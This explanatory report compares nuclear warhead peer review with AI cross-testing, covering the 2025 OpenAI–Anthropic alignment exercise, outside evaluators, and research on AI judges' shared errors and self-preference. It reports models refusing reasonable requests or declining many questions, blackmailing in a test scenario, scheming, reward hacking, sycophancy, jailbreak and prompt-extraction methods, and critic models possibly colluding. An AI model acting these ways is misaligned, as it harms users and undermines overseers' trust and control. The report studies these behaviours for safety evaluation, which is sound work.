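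Los Alamos also has a stake in the W87-1 that it did not have in earlier Livermore designs. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against weapons work at Livermore, reports that the first ten years or more of planned pit production at Los Alamos will be solely for this warhead. Los Alamos would therefore make the plutonium cores for a design it may also have to criticise. In making them, its manufacturing staff may notice problems that Livermore's designers missed. But a finding serious enough to delay the warhead would also leave Los Alamos's production line with less work, which gives it a reason to go easy on the W87-1 that Livermore does not have with the W93.

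The group also suspects that the W87-1 contains significantly novel components, because NNSA wants to certify it using subcritical experiments, which stop short of a nuclear explosion. The group opposes the warhead, and laboratories also run such experiments for other reasons. If the suspicion is right, the old test data will be less useful and the reviewers' independence will matter more.

The government's plans for artificial intelligence could affect that independence. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to give the Department of Energy's national laboratories a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI models. Sharing computers would do little harm, since two teams can run different codes on the same machine. But if Los Alamos and Livermore used the same AI model to predict how plutonium behaves or to help write simulation code, it could introduce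 the same error into both laboratories' warhead assessments, and they would not find it by comparing results.

AI could also help a small Livermore team build a second, independent model of a Los Alamos warhead in much less time, so that reviewers could test more of the designers' assumptions. To avoid sharing errors, each laboratory could train its own AI models for assessing warheads, or at least carry out one full assessment a year without shared AI models. The laboratories should also record which AI models each team used, so that a director told that Livermore agrees with Los Alamos can check whether both relied on the same one.

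## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable AI models, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Both companies published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the work the first major exercise of its kind between AI laboratories. This kind of testing, called cross-evaluation, resembles the interlaboratory review that Los Alamos and Livermore practise.

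The tests examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explained that companies do much of this testing internally and publish the results late or not at all, which makes blind spots more likely. The National Academies committee gave a similar reason for having two weapons laboratories.

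### What each company could see

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The Claude models can answer with or without doing this. OpenAI mostly tested them with reasoning on, while Anthropic left it off in its largest test, so the two reports' results for Claude are not fully comparable.

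All six models were already on sale, and the testers reached them through the companies' public APIs, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models without the filters and extra instructions that come with ChatGPT or the Claude app.

The testers had little more access than customers do. Anthropic's staff could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so they had to leave out every test that depends on it. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the interface their tools supported best.

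### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested whether the models followed instructions in the right order of priority. A developer who builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users should not be able to override. In one test, OpenAI put a password in the system prompt and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. When users pressed the models over several turns to break a system prompt instruction, the two Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models.

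The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content by disguising the request. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The trick that worked best on Claude was putting the request in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that errors by the grading program caused most of the gap between Claude and the reasoning models. For example, a simulated landlord asked for a polite excuse to turn away families and disabled tenants. The program passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and gave a reminder of fair housing law. The program made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude.

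In another test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer. Sonnet 4 and o3 performed best. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority, such as a message from a "program director", but tended to accept claims that its rules had changed during the conversation. o3 tended to resist those claims but give in to appeals to authority. A tester who tried only the tricks that work on o3 would therefore have missed some that work on Sonnet 4.

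OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without letting them look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also invented more. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess.

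The last group of tests looked for scheming, which here includes lying, deliberately doing badly and cheating on a task. OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated jobs, which Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had helped design. In one job, the model has to promise not to use a restricted tool, but can then do much better by breaking the promise. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the average rate of scheming was below 25 per cent for every model. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, but warned that a few jobs could dominate the average. A model that schemed every time in one job and never in the other 12 would average about 8 per cent. So would a model that schemed in 8 per cent of runs in every job, though the difference would matter to a customer.

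### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

For its largest test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4 to play the user. Claude worked from 250 starting ideas and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. It also scored the transcripts, usually without any sign of which model it was scoring. Anthropic's staff then read some of the transcripts.

o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks, when a system prompt encouraged them. A simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it resisted more and often needed an elaborate excuse. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering the user too much. In the worst cases a model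 started by questioning a simulated user's delusions and, after a few turns, encouraged them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most.

o3 was not better at everything. It refused reasonable requests in about 4 per cent of Anthropic's extreme scenarios, against less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. In a fictional situation that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent, although Anthropic had changed the scenario for these two models and did not compare them directly with the rest. A second automated tester, which ran 50 separate investigations of each model, found o3 no safer than the Claude 4 models. How o3 compared with Claude therefore depended partly on which of Anthropic's tests a reader trusted.

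Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". They were not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control, but were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

### Tests built for a different model

Each company used tests it had developed for its own models, and said that exact comparisons were not the aim. OpenAI took multi-turn attacks that human testers had found to work on its own models and replayed them unchanged against Claude. Claude's good score shows that it did not share those weaknesses, but the test did not cover weaknesses specific to Claude. Most of the scheming tasks came from work on OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had likewise built its blackmail scenarios around faults it already knew of in Claude.

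These tests probably made the rival's models look better than they were, but Anthropic's testing set-up made them look worse. It mainly had models use tools, such as a command line, through a plain-text format that Anthropic had optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, typically by claiming to use a tool and then not doing so. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of hidden sabotage, but Anthropic thought most of the difference came from its own set-up, which did not keep the models' private reasoning from one turn to the next.

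To avoid this kind of error, a Livermore team first checks that its computer model reproduces the results of old nuclear tests of the Los Alamos warhead. The AI companies did no equivalent check. They exchanged results before publishing to catch serious misunderstandings, but they could also have let the other company's engineers check each set-up before the tests began. An OpenAI engineer would probably have spotted the tool problem within a day.

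It is harder to say whether either company found a fault in the other's models that the developer had missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic reported generally matched problems it was already working on. Any company would prefer to say that, but sycophancy, at least, was already a public problem for OpenAI. Anthropic wrote that the exercise had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. The companies learned at least as much about their tests as about their models. The exercise is weaker evidence for the value of a rival than the X-ray laser case, in which Los Alamos made a measurement that contradicted the official one.

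Both companies were candid about results that favoured the other. Anthropic reported that o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better, and OpenAI reported that Claude was the best at following the order of priority among instructions. In the competition for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, where the reviewers were also bidders, the customer received the criticism before the designers could answer it. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to the same customers, but they exchanged results privately first.

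The scores apply only to models that were on sale early in the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before the reports came out, and by then Anthropic had also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and found significant progress on misuse. Neither company's results provide much evidence about the models people were using in late 2026.

### The second agreement

Bowman and colleagues had expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. The exercises needed a lot of organising, and each company had to work with models it did not know well. Anthropic thought it would be easier to publish test materials that any developer or outside evaluator could use.

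The companies nevertheless came close to testing each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* disclosed the talks in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the data from its tests.

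Reports disagree about whether the talks had ended. Rai described them as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had drawn up contracts and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary, but that account fits The Information's better, since The Information placed the talks before the summer's security incidents. By December 2026, no repeat of the 2025 exercise had become public, nor had a wider one with other developers.

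La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed in September that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. He admitted that the scheme might be imperfect but thought it would be far more likely to find problems than companies testing their own models. He also said that his competitors had not agreed to it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing safety measures with both competitors that month.

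### Outside evaluators take the job

Government institutes tested OpenAI's models before OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the US and British AI safety institutes ran separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024.

In 2026 the companies promised outsiders much deeper access. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. On 29 September President Trump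 and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

In November OpenAI named its first four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models, including some that OpenAI has not released, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
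- METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is training them.

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and can question the engineers. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

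Anthropic had made the promise first. By December, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay listing five things that AI legislation should contain and the steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for others.

Gray Swan, a startup, tests many developers' models without needing an invitation and publishes a ranking. Its results for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. An outside evaluator does not sell a rival model, but it may still work with a company it judges. Gray Swan, for example, has developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose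 models it ranks.

Even so, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found late in 2026 that much of the testing still happened inside the companies, much like a weapons lab reviewing its own warheads.

### Why the companies preferred third parties

Neither company has explained why the deal failed, but tests by a rival carry several risks that tests by an evaluator do not. One is that the rival could copy the model through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Ehsan points out that a tester who can send a model questions can collect those answers. This is a weak objection to the deal as Rai describes it, because any customer can already buy answers from a commercial model. The objection is much stronger against giving a rival unreleased models, training data or private reasoning, the access that would make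 its review most useful.

The promise not to keep data would have made copying harder, but it could also have made the review worse. OpenAI's staff found errors in their grading by going back to read Claude's answers. If a rival deletes the transcripts too soon, nobody can settle a dispute about a score. The companies could have dealt with this by leaving the transcripts with a third party.

Trade secrets are a broader problem. Ehsan argues that a company that lets a rival probe its model reveals the model's weaknesses to that rival. The company would be harmed immediately, while everyone would share the safety benefit.

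Competition law is another obstacle, although public accounts of the talks do not cite it. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not forbid companies to test each other's products. Two companies that exchange test results on released models probably run little legal risk. Musk's version, in which rivals test each other's models before release and warn of any dangers, is riskier. If it became a rule that no company may release a model without its rivals' consent, each could delay the others' products. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete and do little for safety. By contrast, a company that delays a model on METR's advice has made no agreement with a competitor.

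Liability is a less convincing explanation. Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival's warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". But a written warning from METR or a government institute would also show a court that the company knew of the danger, so a company afraid of lawsuits has a reason to avoid any serious reviewer, even though that legal risk is a reason for the public to want one.

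The companies may also find third parties easier to manage than each other. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator may see source code. But a company could also use this control to delay or soften an embarrassing finding, and evaluators that need its permission for access would find it hard to object. In 2025, each company wrote its own report on the other.

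### The warhead laboratories compared

Los Alamos and Livermore have one customer, the US government, which owns their designs. If a Livermore physicist learns how Los Alamos solved a problem, the government loses nothing and may gain a better warhead. But if Anthropic learns how OpenAI trains its models, OpenAI loses an advantage it paid for.

A Livermore team can have all the secret test data on a Los Alamos warhead, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with roughly the access a paying customer has, with some filters off. But Anthropic could run the complete product thousands of times, which no warhead reviewer has ever been able to do. This large advantage is limited because some of the reasoning models identified their situation as a possible test and may have behaved better as a result.

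The weapons labs are also under more obligation than the AI companies. Congress requires the red teams. INWAP is optional, but Los Alamos and Livermore have kept it going since 2008 because the same agency funds them both and their directors must sign a letter that reaches the President. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models out of goodwill, and when their second agreement stalled, neither had to explain why. The White House accord is voluntary too, so it does not change this.

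The weapons laboratories also have more time. INWAP reviews warheads that are already in service, but a warhead stays in service for decades and the laboratories can repair it. Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's older models came out after OpenAI had released a new one, and millions of people had been using the older models for months. Testing a released product is not wrong in principle, but AI review needs to come mainly before release, when the government institutes tested o1.

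The AI companies did better than the weapons labs in that they published their findings, including examples of their own models' failures, so outsiders can check the reasoning. Livermore's assessments of Los Alamos's warheads are classified.

### Whether only a rival is skilled enough

The best argument for using rivals is that few other people know how to build the most advanced AI models, so peers in the National Academies committee's sense are mostly staff at a handful of companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many doubts about whether the science of outside testing was good enough and about the evaluators' independence.

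The 2025 exercise only partly supports the argument. Anthropic's researchers were highly skilled, but they gave OpenAI's models an unfamiliar tool format because knowing how to build Claude did not tell them how o3 uses tools. OpenAI's tests for scheming came partly from Apollo Research, which does not build competing models. An evaluator inside OpenAI can also ask the engineers how a model works, while Anthropic's researchers could ask only from outside the company. Deep access to a model can make up for some lack of experience building one, and a company is far more likely to give that access to METR than to a competitor.

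Rivals have tests that evaluators lack, built around the failures of a different family of models. The companies could use these tests on each other's models without seeing each other's secrets. Anthropic could give its private tests to an evaluator working inside OpenAI, who would run them on an unreleased model and show Anthropic only a summary, and OpenAI could do the same in return. The evaluator would have to keep the tests secret from the company whose model was being tested, because a good score would mean very little if the company had trained its model on them.

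## AI models as judges of rival models

Developers often use AI models as judges, as Anthropic did in the 2025 exercise, because no staff could read everything a model writes. The judge can be a copy of the model under review or a competitor's model, much as a weapons laboratory can ask its own staff or the rival laboratory to review a warhead.

### How experimenters check a judge

One model produces an answer, a piece of code or a plan, and a second model, the judge, grades it or lists its faults. Experimenters test the judge by comparing its verdicts with known results. They may use an answer key, run the code on hidden tests, or plant errors in a document and count how many the judge finds. They also have to count false alarms, because a judge that objected to everything would never miss a fault.

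AI judges can be useful. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of models that check code, describes earlier work in which trained critic models caught more bugs than people working without help. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person and a critic working together reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

A model is much worse at correcting itself. The same study cites evidence that, without outside feedback, a model's attempts to correct its own reasoning do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. This is a good reason to have a second reviewer, but a copy of the same model without access to the original conversation might do as well as a rival.

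### Similar models make similar mistakes

A rival model is a more useful judge than a copy only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match 82 per cent of the time by chance. If their results actually match 91 per cent of the time, the extra 9 points are half of the 18 points between chance and full agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this basic measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

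They then asked nine judges to mark, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The models also answered the questions as multiple choice, which showed how accurate and how similar they were. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84.

For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model made by Meta. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model answered 51 per cent correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

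Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell but remained substantial, between 0.35 and 0.65. They acknowledged that this does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proving it would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against a third by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

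Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes in a study of 130 models. A competitor's model is therefore likely to be a more independent judge than a model from the same company as the one under review, but this advantage may shrink as models improve.

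Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge accepted mistakes that matched its own and marked correct answers wrong when its own answer was mistaken. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. This is a problem for a developer that uses an older model to check a newer, better one.

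### Preference for a model's own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models that answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgments.

Anonymous review does little to reduce the bias. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8 per cent of it, because a judge can prefer the kind of answer it would have written without knowing which model produced it.

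A model may also prefer its own answers, or those of related models, because they are better, so the comparison with outside judges is important. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels in which no model scores its own work, notes that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality.

Judges favour their relatives less consistently than they favour their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found a preference in nine of the 12 pairings between different models built on Qwen. But *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a large Qwen model was about 3 percentage points harsher on its smaller relative than the other judges were. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama each favoured their own relatives by a similar amount. Developers should therefore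 test a judge for bias, because they cannot infer it from the judge's maker.

### How much a panel of models adds

A developer might hope to cancel out such biases by having many models vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

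The judges were wrong about a third of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. Statisticians estimate that k judges are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent opinions, where ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two similar tasks the best judge clearly beat the panel, though nobody could have identified that judge without the answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in about 0.02 per cent of such cases.

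The formula for faults that two warhead teams both miss, p² + ρp(1 − p), also applies to Kohli's figures. With an average error rate of 32.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.39, two judges would both be wrong on about 19 per cent of the items. Independent errors would reduce this to about 11 per cent. When the first judge is wrong, the second would also be wrong about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent if their errors were independent.

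This calculation assumes that both judges have the average error rate and the average correlation. It also counts a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with most of the 100 people, although some of the sentences were ambiguous. At most 19 per cent could get past both judges and a person who checked every disagreement, because that person would catch the cases where the judges were wrong in different ways. Labelling sentences is also not much like looking for faults in a plan.

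Judges from different companies still shared errors. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two models from OpenAI had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn from the same 100 would be equivalent to four to six independent opinions, so human judges also share errors, but less.

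A second experiment, reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found a less severe version of the problem. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and they still shared errors when the researchers changed the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random starting point of training.

### A rival against a fresh copy

Two 2026 experiments come closer to ordinary review because the reviewer had to find faults in a piece of work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were a fresh copy of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

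GPT-5.4 scored 32 per cent and the fresh copy of Claude 29 per cent on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms. The difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller Gemini model scored 24 per cent, slightly worse than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation.

The two better reviewers found partly different errors. In one run, the copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two copies of Claude together found only 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so Song could not tell whether the gain came from using a different model or simply a better one. Together, the mixed pair missed 65 errors, while two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54.

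Claude was the best reviewer of code and the worst reviewer of the tutorials. The competitors also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, typically by objecting that a real tool or feature did not exist.

Song's results are tentative. They come from a small preprint in which a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The list of errors was in Korean, but most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, so the program may not have counted some of the errors Claude found.

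In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other's. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, and had to submit a final version. Hidden tests checked whether that version worked.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
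|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex's solutions improved after review by either model. Claude's review led to six more correct solutions than Codex's review of its own work, a fairly small difference out of 116 problems. Claude's solutions did not improve when Claude reviewed them, and they got worse when Codex did, because Codex fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had passed.

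The results probably depend more on the reviewer's ability than on whether it is a rival. Claude was the better programmer, so it could help Codex more than Codex could help it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the two explanations. Their instructions also made the harm more likely, since a reviewer that had to submit a program could replace a sound solution with its own. Livermore's reviewers, by contrast, report on a Los Alamos warhead without redesigning it.

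Some researchers have tried to get a similar exchange by having two models criticise each other's answers, sometimes with a person or a third model deciding between them. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such debates made answers more accurate. However, Song points out that these systems typically use several copies of one model, so they are better evidence that debate helps than that using a rival model helps. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers who could see previous reviewers' conclusions simply agreed with them. It is probably better for each model to write down its own judgement before it reads any others, as a Livermore team makes its own assessment of a warhead.

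### Drexler's open agencies

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, has proposed organising advanced AI around competition and criticism, in what he calls an open agency. People state a goal, and several different models write competing plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help choose one. Separate AI agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within schedules and budgets. Drexler argues against giving a difficult task to a single opaque system that makes its own plans and carries them out.

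Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new computer system. Three models might each propose a plan, and others would look for ways each plan could lose data. The hospital's managers would choose a plan, and an agent would move one ward's records. The agent could not start on the next ward until a different model had compared the copies with the originals.

The proposal combines design competition and peer review, which the National Academies committee distinguished. It could also avoid the worst problem of the Reliable Replacement Warhead reviews, because a critic need not have its own plan in the contest. Drexler returned to the subject in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in January 2025 and argued that people do not have to trust AI systems smarter than they are.

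Drexler also argues, correctly, that language models can readily play different roles, but a model has the same training whether it acts as critic or planner. If one model played every role, the hospital's process would be closer to in-house review, and a mistaken belief about the new computer system could pass through every stage.

### Whether shared training removes independence

Even if each part goes to a different developer's model, the models will have learned from much of the same public text, just as the two weapons laboratories share their test data. One could therefore argue that the models are not independent at all, and the high correlation Kohli found between Claude and Gemini supports this.

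A reviewer can be useful without being fully independent. Two judges with Kohli's average figures would both be wrong on 19 per cent of items, which is a lot but less than the 32.5 per cent that one judge alone would get wrong. The hospital would still gain from the second critic, as long as nobody treated its agreement as proof.

Developers can also try to reduce the correlation. Kohli calculated that halving it would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent opinions instead of 2.2. To choose judges, a developer could test several on work with known faults and pick a pair that tends to miss different ones. Running the code against a hidden test or asking an experienced person would help more, because the test does not share the models' beliefs. But faults nobody has thought of are missing from the test set too, and those may be the ones the models are most likely to miss together.

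### Whether models might cooperate against the reviewer

The second objection is that a capable critic model might approve a harmful plan because it shared the planner's aims or expected the planner to return the favour. Models have already cooperated in ways their developer did not intend, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Drexler replies that cooperation becomes harder as the number of participants grows, because any of them can expose the rest. He notes that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and thinks deliberately using diverse AI systems "can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment".

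Drexler's reply depends on the critics deciding independently. Suppose ten critics see a harmful plan and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 89 per cent if they decide independently, but only 20 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. Shared training therefore strengthens both objections, because models with the same blind spots may also have the same inclinations.

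The reply is also much weaker for a debate between two models than for a large group, because there is no third model that might expose a bargain between them. A developer could make any bargain harder to keep by not telling critics whose plan they are reading and giving them no memory of earlier cases. It could also mix deliberately flawed plans with the real ones and retire critics that let the flawed ones through. These tests would work only while critics could not tell them from real plans, and some models in the 2025 exercise already recognised possible tests.

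Other critics doubt that dividing the work helps at all. They argue that weak systems will not matter, and that any system powerful enough to matter will be dangerous by itself. Drexler argues that even a powerful planner can do less harm if it can only propose plans, which other systems must examine and carry out. This seems right for a plan that people can check in small steps, like the hospital's, but much less so for one whose harm would appear only after the last step.

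### Physicists and judge models

Livermore is a good reviewer of Los Alamos partly because it uses different methods, an advantage that could carry over to AI. Livermore runs its own codes, and an AI developer can choose a judge with different training and give it different tools.

An AI judge can also read a whole program, the records of what an agent did and, if the developer allows it, the model's written reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes a method in which one model audits the reasoning behind another judge's verdict, since a biased argument can lead to a verdict that looks reasonable. A red team that interviews an engineer has a similar advantage over one that reads only the final report. The method is less useful if the written reasoning does not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

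Sending such material to a competitor's model would raise the same worries about trade secrets as the failed testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could avoid this by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers.

Unlike warhead reviewers, AI judges have no careers at stake. A Livermore physicist who finds a serious flaw in a Los Alamos warhead gains standing among colleagues, and one who misses it may have to explain why for years. A model's motive to search hard must come from its training and instructions, but a harsh review won't leave it with a lasting grudge.

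A model can be biased even though it has no career interests. Los Alamos could suspect Livermore's reviewers in 2006 because Livermore wanted the contract, but the AI medical judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had nothing to win and still favoured their own answers. A model also has no personal reputation to protect. Its developer does, but may be slow to learn about a mistake that copies of the same judge may be making for thousands of customers.

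The clearest difference is that the director of Los Alamos has to answer for the annual assessment, whereas a judge model cannot answer for its verdicts. So somebody at the company has to decide how far to trust the model and take the blame if it is wrong. That person will be tempted to read only the cases where the judges disagree, because there are far fewer of them. But Kohli's panels were wrong about one time in 11 when they were unanimous, so that person should also read a random sample of the cases where every judge agreed.
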